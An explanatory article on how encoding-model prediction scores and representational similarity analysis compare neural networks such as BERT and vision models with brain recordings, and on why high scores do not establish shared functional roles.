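# Brain-Prediction Scores and Representational Similarity as Tests of Functional Analogy

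## What it would take for a network component to share a cognitive role

Brain-prediction scores and representational similarity scores measure how closely the activity inside an artificial neural network matches activity recorded from a brain. For both, researchers give a network and a group of people the same pictures or the same story and compare the responses. A brain-prediction score measures how well the network's activity predicts the brain's. A similarity score measures whether items that evoke similar responses in the network also evoke similar responses in the brain. Neuroscientists use both scores to study vision and language. When part of a network scores high, they or their readers often go on to conclude that it does the job of the brain area it matches.

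*Shared functional specialization in transformer-based language models and the human brain* (Kumar, Sumers and colleagues, 2024) compared the language model BERT with brain scans of 63 people who had listened to spoken stories. BERT contains 144 small components called attention heads. For each head, the team measured how well its output predicted activity in a given region of cortex and how much information the output held about a grammatical relation, such as the one between a verb and its direct object. In posterior temporal cortex, part of the brain's language system, heads with more information about direct objects tended to predict activity better. Earlier research had already linked posterior temporal areas to combining verbs with the nouns they govern.

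Kumar and colleagues do not claim that the heads that link verbs to objects do what posterior temporal cortex does, although the heads seem to. They write that the head outputs are "not positioned to serve as mechanistic models of cortical language processing", and they found no one-to-one mapping between heads, grammatical relations and brain areas.

### Inside the network

A neural network is a program built from many simple units arranged in layers. Numbers called weights set how strongly each unit affects the units after it, and training adjusts the weights until the network performs its task well. Grujičić's *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition* describes image-recognition networks in which the input layer receives a picture, hidden layers process it, and the output layer produces a label such as "orange". For each input, every unit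 takes on a value called its activation, and the activations of a layer form a long list of numbers. Researchers compare this list with brain activity.

BERT works on text, and its training task is to fill in missing words. It has 12 layers with 12 attention heads in each. Every word has its own list of 768 numbers, which each layer revises, and the attention heads are the only components that move information from one word to another. Take the phrase "hatch the secret plan", an example from Kumar and colleagues. A head multiplies each word's list by three tables of learned weights, which yields three shorter lists per word: a query, a key and a value. It then compares the query of "plan" with the key of every word in the passage. The better the match, the larger the weight that word receives. The head's output for "plan" is a weighted sum of values,

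z_plan = Σ_j a_j v_j

where v_j is the value of word j, and a_j is its weight, which grows with the match q_plan · k_j (the weights add up to one). If "hatch" gets most of the weight, the output consists mostly of the value of "hatch", and the list for "plan" comes to reflect that someone is hatching the plan and not, say, abandoning it. The output has 64 numbers. The layer joins the outputs of its 12 heads, blends them into a new 768-number list for each word and passes the lists on.

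### What brain recordings measure

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), the method used in the BERT study, tracks changes in blood oxygen, which lag neural activity by a few seconds, according to the review *Spatiotemporal patterns of spontaneous brain activity*. One voxel, the scanner's unit of space, covers about a cubic millimetre and contains an estimated one to two million neurons and other cells, according to *Gene transcription profiles associated with inter-modular hubs and connection distance*. Kumar and colleagues averaged voxels into 1,000 larger patches of cortex and had one image every 1.5 seconds. Each image spanned roughly three to five words of a story, so they also averaged the network's numbers over those words. Data like these cannot isolate the step from "hatch" to "plan", which takes place at a single word.

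Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages on the scalp, and magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the magnetic fields of the same activity. Both have millisecond timing, but *Shape-changing electrode array for minimally invasive large-scale intracranial brain activity mapping* puts their spatial resolution at centimetres to millimetres. Different patterns of activity in the cortex can also produce identical readings at the scalp, as Stockart, Robin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within*. Better sensors would not remove this ambiguity.

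Intracranial recording avoids most of this by placing electrodes on or in the brain. A standard contact records a population of neurons spanning several cubic millimetres, with a signal-to-noise ratio ten to a hundred times that of scalp EEG, and fine wires can pick up single neurons. Coverage is limited because the participants are mostly patients with drug-resistant epilepsy, and surgeons put the electrodes where they suspect the seizures start. Some areas go unsampled, and no two patients have the same layout.

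A separate difficulty is deciding which piece of cortex counts as "the language area". Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev (2024), in *The language network as a natural kind*, recommend finding it separately in each person by comparing responses to sentences and to pronounceable nonsense ("u bizby acworrily mape las pome"). The areas that respond more to sentences vary in place and size between brains and lie beside areas with other functions, so averaging many brains on a common map blurs neighbouring areas together. Kumar and colleagues used a common map, and they name imprecise localization as one possible reason why Broca's area, a frontal region long associated with grammar, showed little connection to the grammatical heads even though BERT predicted its activity well.

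### Functional role and functional analogy

The functional role of a component has four parts: its input, the operation it performs, what uses its output, and what fails when someone removes it. The table lists these for one BERT head and for the human language network, the set of left frontal and temporal areas that Fedorenko and colleagues describe.

| Part of the role | Attention head in BERT | Language network in the brain |
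| --- | --- | --- |
| Input | Lists of numbers for up to 512 words or word pieces, all at once | Speech, writing or sign, by way of perceptual areas; in speaking or writing, an intended meaning |
| Operation | Weighted sum of values, with weights from query–key matches | Plausibly, retrieving words and constructions from memory and combining them |
| Downstream use | Joins 11 other heads, feeds the next layer, and in the end a guess at a missing word | Motor planning for speech; areas for reasoning, social understanding and following narratives |
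| Effect of removal | Whatever the network does worse with the head switched off | Aphasia, a loss of the ability to produce and understand language |

The head's operation is known exactly, since it is written in the program. For the brain, that row is the least certain of the four, and the evidence for the bottom two is stronger. *Causal Contributions of the Domain-General (Multiple Demand) and the Language-Selective Brain Networks* summarizes lesion studies in which damage to the language network impairs language but spares other cognitive abilities. However, when a stroke destroys these areas in early childhood, a language network can develop in the right hemisphere with no discernible effect on behaviour, so the role is not permanently tied to one piece of tissue. As for downstream use, Ivanova and Kanwisher (2025) are among those who propose that the language network is too limited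 to understand a text deeply by itself and has to export information to regions that build mental models of people, objects and places. If they are right, what makes it a language network depends in good part on where it sends its output.

A functional analogy is the claim that a network component has the same functional role as a brain region or cognitive faculty, at a stated level of detail. The modeller has to say which features of the model carry over to the brain. In *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues give the example of a model that detects edges in an image by computing a difference of Gaussians, which means subtracting a wide blur from a narrow one. A researcher may hold that cells in the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay between eye and cortex, also compute such a difference, without claiming that they match the exact shape of the model's curve.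 And no one supposes that a brain area has as many neurons as the model's layer has units.

The claim that a network component and a brain region share a cognitive role can be trivially true or clearly false, depending on how the role is described. Nearly every attention head in BERT shares the role of "using other words to interpret this one" with the language network, but probably no patch of cortex qualifies if the role requires queries and keys of 64 numbers each. The interesting analogies use a description between these extremes. For example, a head and a region might both bind a verb to its object and pass the result to whatever mechanism works out who did what.

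### Four claims behind the word "alignment"

A car's speedometer and its cruise control both carry the car's speed, but they use it differently. The speedometer needle only shows the speed to the driver, while the cruise control subtracts the speed from a target and adjusts the throttle. The car still holds its speed uphill if the needle is disconnected, but slows down if the cruise control is. Suppose an engineer records the needle's angle and the speed signal inside the cruise control during an hour of driving, and fits a straight line from one to the other. The line will predict the next hour almost perfectly, but the engineer couldn't work out from the two recordings which part does which job.

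Researchers say "aligned" of brains and networks in at least four senses, and the car separates some of them:

1. The component predicts brain data.
2. It carries the same information as the brain region.
3. It performs the same operation.
4. It plays the same role in its system.

Even researchers who distinguish successful prediction from stronger claims of similarity use "alignment" differently. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) uses it for successful prediction, which it finds in speakers of Mandarin, English and French, and separates this from any claim that brain and model compute alike. In *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, Jia (2026) uses "correspondence" for any reproducible statistical association and reserves "alignment" for models that pass several stricter tests.

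A model's features can predict a neural response without sharing much information of interest with the brain. As Jia points out, they may do so because they carry the timing of the words or how common each word is, both of which vary over the course of a story and affect the brain's response. A later paper, Jia's *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (2026), therefore calls for separate evidence for each claim. Predicting new data shows that the features hold some useful information. Crediting the trained model in particular requires its features to predict better than matched controls, such as random features with the same number of dimensions. A claim about computation also requires showing that removing one candidate quantity from the features, such as how unexpected each word is, selectively damages the prediction.

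"Carries the same information" is ambiguous. In the weak sense, it means that an observer can read the information off the activity. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, use a stronger sense: activity represents something only if an observer can reliably decode it and changing the activity also changes the system's behaviour in the expected way. The needle and the cruise control carry the same information in the weak sense, but only the cruise control affects the throttle.

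Lampinen and colleagues also describe an experiment, using networks that researchers fully control, in which shared information and shared computation did not correspond. A small network learned to output two properties of its input, one easy (a simple linear function) and one hard (a highly nonlinear one), and did so perfectly on new inputs. In the layer just before the output, the easy property accounted for over 50% of the variation in activity and the hard one for only about 5%. The hard property had almost no influence on similarity analysis, in which this network scored as very similar to a network that computed only the easy property and very different from one that computed only the hard property.

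Two components can also do the same job and still score poorly. Networks that had learned the same set of hard tasks looked less similar to one another than to networks that had learned easier tasks from the same inputs. The strongest of the four claims can therefore hold without the weaker ones. A low score is weak evidence against an analogy, just as a high score may be weak evidence for it.

### What recorded activity can reach

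*Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* (Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues, 2015) shows which causal conclusions follow from recordings like these. The most favourable case is an encoding model, which predicts brain activity, in an experiment where the stimulus comes first. Because the experimenter controls and randomizes the stimulus, any activity that varies with it must be an effect of it. This conclusion concerns the input side of a region's role, and it leaves open whether the stimulus acts on the region directly or through other regions.

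Further analysis of the same recordings can sometimes narrow that down. Weichwald and colleagues recorded EEG from 18 men who saw on-screen instructions either to rest or to plan a reaching movement. They combined the encoding model with a decoding model, which infers the instruction from the brain activity. Together, the models gave evidence that the instruction affected rhythms in some higher areas, including the anterior cingulate cortex, only through other cortical processes.

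A score for an attention head relates the region to the stimulus less directly, because it uses the head's output in place of a description of the story. A high score shows that the region responds to something in the story that the head's output also tracks. Because grammar is not varied independently of word rate, word frequency or topic in a natural story, control experiments are needed to determine which of them the region responds to.

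A brain-prediction score can give only indirect evidence of an operation. Suppose a region's activity tracks the direct objects of spoken sentences even after an analysis has accounted for every simpler property. Direct objects are not labeled in the sound, so some process in the brain must have identified them. The score does not show whether that process occurs in the region or upstream of it, or what steps it involves.

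Downstream use is even harder to establish. Weichwald and colleagues show that brain activity that precedes and predicts a response is only a potential cause of it, because a hidden process may drive both. Recordings are better at ruling causes out, because activity that is statistically independent of a response did not produce it, as long as no two influences cancel exactly. But the scores in the BERT study did not include any response from the participants, who listened while lying in the scanner.

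That leaves the effect of removal, and testing that requires removing something. Jia's ablation tests delete a quantity from the features used to predict brain activity, but they leave the brain itself intact. In the network, a researcher can easily run the real test by switching off any head with a line of code. In people, the evidence comes from strokes, degenerative disease, and surgical patients whose implanted electrodes can stimulate the brain as well as record from it.

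## How brain-prediction and representational similarity scores are computed

A layer of BERT yields 768 numbers for every word of a story, and a brain scan yields one number for every patch of cortex. Nobody knows in advance which of the 768 numbers, if any, correspond to which patch. Researchers who use encoding models therefore fit a regression for each patch or voxel to find the weighted combination of network units that best predicts its activity. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) doesn't require matching units to patches. Researchers instead tabulate how much each system's responses differ between stimuli, then compare the tables.

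### Fitting an encoding model

In *Only Brains Align with Brains*, Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026) applied both methods to a public dataset of fMRI recordings from ten people watching three-second video clips. They fitted their regressions on 1,000 clips that each participant saw three times, and kept another 102, which each participant saw ten times, for testing. The researchers ran the same clips through 47 image and video networks and recorded activations from up to 15 layers of each. They then compressed each layer's activations to 5,919 numbers per clip with a random projection, which multiplies the activations by a table of random numbers and roughly preserves the distances between clips.

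The activations and the recording then have to line up in time, despite the lag of the fMRI signal. With short, separate clips, a preliminary analysis can estimate one response per voxel per clip, as it did in this dataset. For a continuous film or story, *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework* (Dupré la Tour, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Gallant, 2025) describes making several copies of every feature and delaying each copy by a different amount. If the scanner takes an image every two seconds, the delays are 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 seconds. The model then predicts the activity at second 30 from the features at seconds 22, 24, 26, 28 and 30, with a separate weight for each feature at each delay. This allows for voxels in which the blood responds faster or slower than elsewhere, but it requires five times as many weights. One layer of BERT would need 3,840 per voxel.

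For each voxel separately, the researcher now looks for the weights that minimize

Σ_t (y_t − x_t · w)² + λ Σ_j w_j²

where y_t is the voxel's response to stimulus t (or at time t), x_t is the list of network activations that goes with it, and w_j is the weight on unit j. The first sum is the squared prediction error. The second is the penalty that gives ridge regression its name: it makes large weights costly, and λ sets how costly. The solution is

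w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ Xᵀy

where the rows of X are the lists x_t, y collects the voxel's responses, and I is the identity matrix.

Höfling and colleagues fit 5,919 weights per voxel using only 1,000 clips. With so many more weights than clips, an ordinary regression (λ = 0) can usually reproduce the training responses exactly, including their noise, whichever network supplied the activations. The penalty rules out most of these accidental fits. For a single unit, the formula reduces to w = Σ x_t y_t / (Σ x_t² + λ). With λ = 1, the weight is 99% of its unpenalized value if the unit's squared activations add up to 100, but only 50% if they add up to 1. With many units, the same shrinkage applies to each independent direction in which the layer's activity varies.

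Ridge regression therefore favours whatever varies most in the network. With noisy data, the small network that Lampinen and colleagues studied would predict a voxel that tracked the easy property better than one that tracked the hard property, because the hard property accounted for little of the network's activity.

To choose λ, researchers fit the model on part of the training data with each of several values, check the predictions on the rest, and keep the value that predicts best. Höfling and colleagues tried 19 values, from a billionth to a billion. When a model contains several sets of features, Dupré la Tour and colleagues recommend a separate penalty for each set, and they give an example where this changes the interpretation. In a person watching film clips, labels for the objects and actions on screen predicted activity in areas that respond to categories such as faces and bodies,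 and also in early visual areas and areas sensitive to motion. Because objects and motion go together in films, the labels carried some information about motion. Once the model also contained direct measurements of motion, with their own penalty, the labels predicted activity only in the category areas.

Next comes the test. The researcher applies the fitted weights to the activations for the held-out stimuli and compares the predicted responses ŷ_t with the recorded ones. (The held-out data must be independent of the training data, which takes care when both come from one continuous story.) One common measure of the match is the correlation coefficient r. Another is

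R² = 1 − Σ_t (y_t − ŷ_t)² / Σ_t (y_t − ȳ)²

where ȳ is the mean of the recorded responses. R² is the stricter of the two. If every prediction departs from the mean in the right direction but twice as far as it should, r is 1 and R² is 0. The choice of layer can also inflate a score, since the best of 15 layers will look good partly by luck. Höfling and colleagues guarded against this by choosing the layer on the training clips and reporting its score on the test clips.

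Dupré la Tour and colleagues conclude from a successful prediction only that some of the information in the features is also present in the brain activity. This is the first of the four claims that "alignment" can stand for, and a weak form of the second.

### The noise ceiling

A voxel's response to the same clip varies between showings. An encoding model makes the same prediction each time, so it can't account for this variation, and even a perfect model would score below 1. The noise ceiling is an estimate of that perfect model's score.

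Suppose the repeatable part of a voxel's response has variance S across stimuli, and the noise on a single showing has variance N. Averaging k showings divides the noise variance by k. The share of the variance that a model could in principle explain is then

S / (S + N/k)

which is the ceiling for R², and its square root is the ceiling for r. With S = 1 and N = 4, the ceiling for r is 0.45 after one showing and 0.85 after ten. Now take a model that reaches r = 0.50 on the ten-showing average. Against single showings, the same model would reach only about 0.26. Dividing each figure by its own ceiling gives 0.59 both times, so the normalized score no longer depends on how often the participants saw the clips.

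Normalization can inflate scores in noisy voxels. In a voxel with a ceiling of 0.1, a chance correlation of 0.05 becomes a score of 0.5, so researchers often leave out the noisiest voxels. The calculation also treats everything that changes between showings as noise, including real mental events such as recognizing a clip or getting bored with it. It requires repeated showings, so when people hear a story only once, researchers can use other people's brain responses as the reference instead.

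A normalized score of 1 means some weighted mixture of the network's units predicts all of the voxel's repeatable response to the test stimuli. Other networks, with different units and weights, may also score 1.

### From response patterns to a similarity score

RSA grew out of an idea from psychology. In 1970 Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman argued that a person's internal representation of a square need not be square. It only has to be closer to the representation of a rectangle than to that of something very different, such as a taste. They called this kind of match a second-order isomorphism because it holds between two sets of relations: the similarities among objects and those among their representations.

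Kriegeskorte and colleagues turned the idea into a method for brain data in *Representational similarity analysis* (2008). The method lets researchers test computational models against recordings without first deciding which model unit corresponds to which voxel or neuron. It also lets them compare different types of recording without matching individual measurements.

*Comparison of deep neural networks to spatio-temporal cortical dynamics* (Cichy, Khosla and colleagues, 2016) used representational similarity analysis to compare an eight-layer object-recognition network with fMRI and MEG recordings from 15 people. The stimuli were 118 photographs of objects. Each photograph produces a pattern of activations in each layer of the network and a pattern of voxel responses in each small piece of cortex. For each pair of photographs, the researchers computed how much the two patterns differed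 within the same layer or piece of cortex. They used 1 minus the Spearman correlation, which compares the rank order of the responses and ignores their exact sizes. For MEG, they instead measured how accurately a classifier could use the sensor readings to tell the two photographs apart.

These values fill a representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM) with 118 rows and 118 columns. The matrix is symmetric and has zeros on its diagonal, so it contains 6,903 distinct values. All the RDMs are the same size, however many units, voxels or sensors they were computed from, and the last step is to correlate the values in one with the values in another. Cichy and colleagues correlated each layer's RDM with RDMs from all over the cortex and with a separate MEG RDM for every millisecond.

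The result depends on the distance measure. The most direct choice is Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between two patterns a and b:

d(a, b) = √ Σ_i (a_i − b_i)²

Höfling and colleagues, like many others, used correlation distance, which is 1 minus the Pearson correlation between the patterns. Kieval (2022), in *Mapping representational mechanisms with deep neural networks*, points out that this amounts to subtracting each pattern's mean and then measuring the angle between the patterns. A pattern therefore counts as identical to a copy that is twice as strong, or that is higher by the same amount in every voxel. This is convenient if the overall level of activity doesn't matter. But two stimuli that evoke no response produce patterns of pure noise, which correlate at around 0, so their correlation distance is around 1. The RDM would then show a large difference between the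 stimuli, even though the recording contains nothing that distinguishes them.

Noise distorts Euclidean distances too. It pushes patterns apart in random directions, which makes most distances look too large. If the experiment repeated its stimuli, researchers can correct for this by computing the difference between two patterns separately in two halves of the data, then multiplying the two differences voxel by voxel. The noise in the two halves is unrelated, so it cancels on average.

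The basic version of RSA fits no weights, so every included voxel affects the result, however little it has to do with the stimuli. Kieval discusses an example from inferior temporal cortex, an area involved in recognizing objects. When Kriegeskorte and colleagues selected its most responsive voxels, the RDM showed a clear separation between faces and bodies. The separation weakened as they added voxels, and at 10,000 it had almost disappeared. In a regression, by contrast, each voxel has its own model, so an unresponsive voxel does not affect the others.

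Fodor (2025), in *How well do language models describe the brain*, reanalysed six fMRI datasets with 74 participants who had read or listened to language, and found that encoding models and RSA generally gave similar results for the relative fit of different language models. This agreement is weak evidence about functional roles, though, because some differences between systems affect neither score.

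### Two systems that match perfectly

In a simple example, a display has a left light and a right light, which give four stimuli: neither light on, left only, right only, and both. System A has two units, one that responds to the left light and one that responds to the right. System B also has two units. If system A's responses are plotted as points on a plane, rotating those points by 45 degrees around the origin gives system B's responses.

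| Stimulus | A, unit 1 | A, unit 2 | B, unit 1 | B, unit 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Left only | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Right only | 0 | 1 | −0.71 | 0.71 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |

To build the RDMs, take the Euclidean distance between each pair of rows. For "left only" and "right only", system A gives √(1² + 1²) = 1.41, and system B gives √(1.41² + 0²) = 1.41. For "left only" and "both", A gives √(0² + 1²) = 1, and B gives √(0.71² + 0.71²) = 1. The other four pairs agree as well, and both systems end up with this RDM:

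| | Neither | Left only | Right only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Left only | 1 | 0 | 1.41 | 1 |
| Right only | 1 | 1.41 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1.41 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The correlation between the two RDMs is 1. An encoding model without a penalty also gives a perfect score, because two equations turn A into B without error:

B₁ = 0.71 A₁ − 0.71 A₂
B₂ = 0.71 A₁ + 0.71 A₂

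Testing on held-out data would not reveal any difference, because a researcher who fitted these weights on "left only" and "right only" would predict the responses to the other two stimuli exactly.

Yet no unit in B behaves like a unit in A. Each unit in A signals whether one particular light is on, regardless of the other. The first unit in B signals how the lights differ. It goes up when only the left light is on, goes down when only the right light is on, and stays at zero when both are on or both are off. The second unit in B signals how many lights are on.

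Each system can feed a unit in a next stage. System A's unit switches on when A₁ + A₂ exceeds 1.5, which happens only when both lights are on. System B's unit switches on when B₁ is above 0.5 or below −0.5, which happens when exactly one light is on. The first arrangement could serve as a safety interlock that needs two signals at once, and the second as an alarm for a failed bulb. The two outputs therefore have different uses, and removing System A would cause a different failure from removing System B. The scores remain perfect because they are computed without data from the next stage.

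Recording from the next stage as well would reveal the difference in this case, because the correlation between the two output units' RDMs is exactly 0. Matching the components more closely would not have helped. Even if B were an exact copy of A, the researcher could still connect one system to the interlock and the other to the bulb alarm. Systems with different units can also share a role. If B fed a unit that switched on when B₂ exceeded 1, both systems would detect two lights at once.

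### What each measure ignores

The rotation leaves the score unchanged for a different reason in each method. A linear map can reweight the network's units and mix them in any proportion, so any reversible mixing of the units, including rotation and stretching, leaves an unpenalized regression score unchanged. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) add in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that this holds only for the predicting system, and that such changes to the predicted system can alter the score. A network can therefore contain a great deal that the brain region lacks and still predict the region well.

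Kornblith and colleagues also proved that a measure unaffected by every reversible linear mixing gives the same result for any two layers with at least as many units as there are stimuli, as long as the stimuli produce linearly independent patterns. The score is then meaningless. Höfling and colleagues would have faced a specific case of this problem with 5,919 features and 1,000 clips. Encoding studies avoid it by testing on new stimuli and by adding the ridge penalty, which also makes the regression sensitive to stretching. The regression remains insensitive to rotation, because rotating the activations leaves the total squared weight unchanged.

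Rotating, reflecting or shifting the whole set of patterns doesn't affect Euclidean RSA, because the distances between patterns stay the same. Correlating the RDMs also removes the effect of overall scale. The order of the units doesn't matter either, since reordering them is a special case of rotation and reflection. Stretching the patterns more in some directions than in others does affect the score. Correlation distance removes each pattern's own mean and scale, but rotation generally affects it because rotation can change a pattern's mean. Correlation distance can't be used in the two-light example because, with only two units, some patterns are completely flat after the mean is subtracted, and correlation with a flat pattern is undefined.

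Other measures draw the line elsewhere. Kornblith and colleagues introduced centered kernel alignment (CKA) for comparing networks. With X and Y as the activations of the two systems, after subtraction of each unit's mean,

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖² stands for the sum of the squared entries. Like Euclidean RSA, it disregards rotation and overall scale but responds to unequal stretching. One-to-one matching is less forgiving about mixing: it pairs each unit in one system with a single unit in the other and averages the correlations within the pairs.

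System C is system A with the responses of its second unit multiplied by ten. The table compares A with B and with C to show how the measures differ.

| Measure | A and B (rotated) | A and C (stretched) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear map, no penalty | 1 | 1 |
| Correlation of Euclidean RDMs | 1 | 0.50 |
| CKA | 1 | 0.71 |
| Best one-to-one matching | 0.71 | 1 |

One-to-one matching detects the rotation that the other three measures miss, but it misses the stretching because the correlation between two units does not depend on how strongly either responds. The measures therefore do not form a single scale from loose to strict, and a researcher choosing one must decide which differences should count.

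Kornblith and colleagues give arguments for and against a score that ignores stretching. If the next layer divides its weights on the second unit by ten, C works exactly as A did, which is a reason to give the pair a perfect score. However, networks that start from different random weights develop similar directions of large variation during training, which suggests that the size of a response is meaningful and that a measure should be sensitive to it. Anyone interested in functional roles has some reason to prefer the first argument, because it depends on what the next layer does. But a score that allows for every compensation the next layer could make does not show which one that layer actually makes.

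In *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) show that CKA and several related measures express how well the best linear readouts from two systems agree, averaged over many possible quantities. A linear readout is a weighted sum of the activity of a system's units, and the best one uses the weights that most accurately estimate a given quantity. A high score therefore concerns what a later stage could extract. In the two-light example, every weighted sum available from A is also available from B, but their roles differ because the later stages extract different things. Kieval has the same worry about using networks to analyse brain data, because the networks pick up any available correlation, whether or not later processes in the brain use that information.

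### Near-perfect scores in less artificial cases

Real scores fall short of 1, and even a score near 1 can hide a large difference. In *The topology of representational geometry*, Brown and Farivar (2025) placed 1,000 points on the surface of a doughnut and then flattened the doughnut into a ring. The Spearman correlation between the two RDMs was 0.986, even though flattening merges the top of the tube with the bottom. A position on the doughnut's surface takes two circular variables, one around the central hole and one around the tube. The correlation stays high because distances across the whole ring are much larger than the height of the tube. Both shapes occur in brain activity. The activity patterns of cells in visual cortex that respond to the orientation of a line form a ring, and those of grid cells, which track a rat's location, form a doughnut.

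Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, produced a similar mismatch by training. They trained 40 small image networks to recognize handwritten digits, and for half of them they added a term to the training objective that pushed units to specialize in a single digit. Both kinds of network classified about 98.5% of digits correctly. By RSA, the specialized networks resembled the ordinary ones as closely as the ordinary ones resembled one another (0.961 against 0.958). CKA was 0.976 in both comparisons.

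Units in the specialized networks responded sharply to one digit, while units in the ordinary networks responded in a graded way to several. In one layer, the tendency of units with the same preferred digit to connect to one another was almost twice as strong in the specialized networks. Behaviour differed less. On heavily blurred digits, the specialized networks got 28% right and the ordinary ones 32%. Bertram and colleagues describe "fundamentally different internal architectures", which seems too strong for some of their measurements, and the layers as a whole were still used to recognize digits in both kinds of network. But the result undermines claims about individual units that rest on RSA or CKA, because neither measure detected a deliberate change in what the units do.

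The same team found that a small part of a neural population can account for its similarity score. In recordings from the retina and primary visual cortex of mice, a well-chosen 5% of the neurons brought the similarity measures close to their maximum. RSA and CKA stayed close to it even when the researchers picked the neurons at random. A high score for a whole layer may likewise depend on a few of its units, and it is not evidence that the rest resemble anything in the brain region.

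## Benchmark results and comparison with other brains

Most published scores are for whole layers or whole networks. These scores became influential because networks trained only to recognize objects or predict words matched brain activity better than models neuroscientists had designed by hand, and because the match seemed to follow the order in which the brain processes information.

### Object recognition and visual cortex

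Visual information enters the primate cortex at an area called V1, where neurons respond to edges. It reaches inferior temporal (IT) cortex largely through an intermediate area, V4. A simple classifier can use IT activity to identify the object an animal is looking at, despite changes in the object's size, position and angle. Researchers had good models of V1 by the early 2010s, but not of V4 or IT.

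Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014), in *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, recorded from 168 sites in IT and 128 in V4 in two macaques as they looked at thousands of images. Each image showed an object from one of eight categories, such as a chair or a face, against an unrelated background. The team generated nearly 6,000 small networks. A third had random settings, a third came from a search for accurate object recognition, and a third from a search for accurate prediction of IT. Recognition accuracy correlated with the IT score at 0.55 among the random networks and 0.78 among those from the recognition search. The best recognizers predicted IT as well as the networks from the IT-prediction search.

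The team next built a larger, four-layer network and tuned it on pictures of other objects. Its top layer predicted 48.5% of the explainable variance at the median IT site, almost twice as much as the best earlier model. Its third layer predicted 51.7% in V4, more than the top or bottom layer did. The team used brain data only to fit the regression weights that linked the network to each recording site.

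Yamins and colleagues tested whether sorting pictures into the right categories is enough to predict IT by scoring a hypothetical model that had only the correct category labels. It predicted IT less well than the network did, and predicted almost nothing in V4. They concluded that the demands of object recognition, acting on a layered architecture, had shaped both areas, and that V4 may have evolved or developed to support the computation in IT.

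Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues (2018) found in *Brain-Score* that the link between accuracy and brain score weakened once networks could name about 70% of the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. Some smaller networks had higher brain scores than many of the most accurate ones. Höfling and colleagues cite later work by Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) on the breakdown of this relationship, and suggest that networks now improve by finding solutions that need not resemble the brain's. The 2014 finding is still good evidence that learning to recognize objects makes a weak network more like IT, but it gives little reason to prefer one strong network to another.

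### Network depth and the order of visual areas

If V4 matches a middle layer and IT a late one, the sequence of layers might correspond to the sequence of processing in the brain. Cichy and colleagues tested this in people, using similarity analysis and a network trained to recognize 683 kinds of object. Early layers matched activity only in the occipital lobe at the back of the brain, where visual processing begins. Later layers matched regions farther forward in both the ventral stream, which leads to IT, and the dorsal stream, which leads to the parietal lobe.

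The researchers also used MEG recordings to find how long after a picture appeared each layer best matched the brain. Deeper layers tended to peak later, with a rank correlation of 0.35 between depth and peak time. This correlation came from the last four layers, as the trend among the first four was weak and in the opposite direction.

To find out where the order came from, the team repeated the comparison with other versions of the network. A network trained to classify scenes showed a similar correlation (0.44). Networks trained on randomly assigned labels or on images of pure noise showed none, and in an untrained network the order was reversed (−0.6). The untrained network matched V1 better than the trained one did, but matched IT worse. Cichy and colleagues inferred that a layered architecture is enough for some similarity to the brain, but that the ordering requires training on a realistic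 task. They took the result as support for the view that the brain processes objects in successive stages.

The ordering is harder to explain away than a single high score because it involves many layers and areas. But any two systems that build complex features out of simple ones could show it, even if they use different operations at each step.

Later work on macaques has reproduced the order for standard networks. *Inconsistencies between human and macaque lesion data can be resolved*, for example, reports that the first half of an object-recognition network predicted V4 better than the second half did, while the second half was better for IT. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* compared networks with the same architecture but different training. V4 usually matched a higher layer than V1 did, but both areas matched the same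 layer when the network was untrained or had been trained to find edges, solve jigsaw puzzles or locate vanishing points. In networks trained on several of these simple visual tasks, the higher layers also kept most of the predictive power of the lower ones. A layer's position in the network therefore isn't enough to show which area it resembles.

### Forty-three language models

In *The neural architecture of language*, Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021) applied the same approach to language. They scored 43 models, from simple tables of word meanings to transformers (networks built around attention, such as BERT), on three sets of brain recordings. They located each participant's language areas by comparing responses to sentences and nonsense, the localizer that Fedorenko and colleagues recommend. They then fitted a linear encoding model on 80% of the material, tested it on the other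 20%, and reported the score of each model's best layer.

GPT2-xl scored highest overall. It is a large version of GPT-2, a 2019 model trained to predict the next word of a text.

| Recording | Participants | Material | Noise ceiling (r) | GPT2-xl score, relative to ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| fMRI | 10 | 627 sentences, read one at a time in short passages | 0.32 | Close to 100% |
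| Electrodes on the surface of the brain | 5 | 52 eight-word sentences, read word by word | 0.17 | Close to 100% |
| fMRI | 5 | Spoken stories of about five minutes | 0.20 | 32% |

Earlier models had reached at most 30 to 50% of the ceiling. Models that scored high on the first dataset also tended to score high on the second (r = 0.50) and the third (r = 0.63), although the participants and materials differed.

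A score "close to 100%" is relative to a ceiling. The researchers estimated each ceiling by predicting one person's brain activity from that of the others, then extrapolating to an unlimited number of people. At a ceiling of 0.32, a perfect score means that the model's predictions correlate with the recordings at 0.32, which corresponds to about a tenth of the variance in the recordings. For the electrode data, a perfect score corresponds to about 3% of the variance. The rest is probably mostly noise, but it also includes any part of a person's response that can't be predicted from other people's brain activity.

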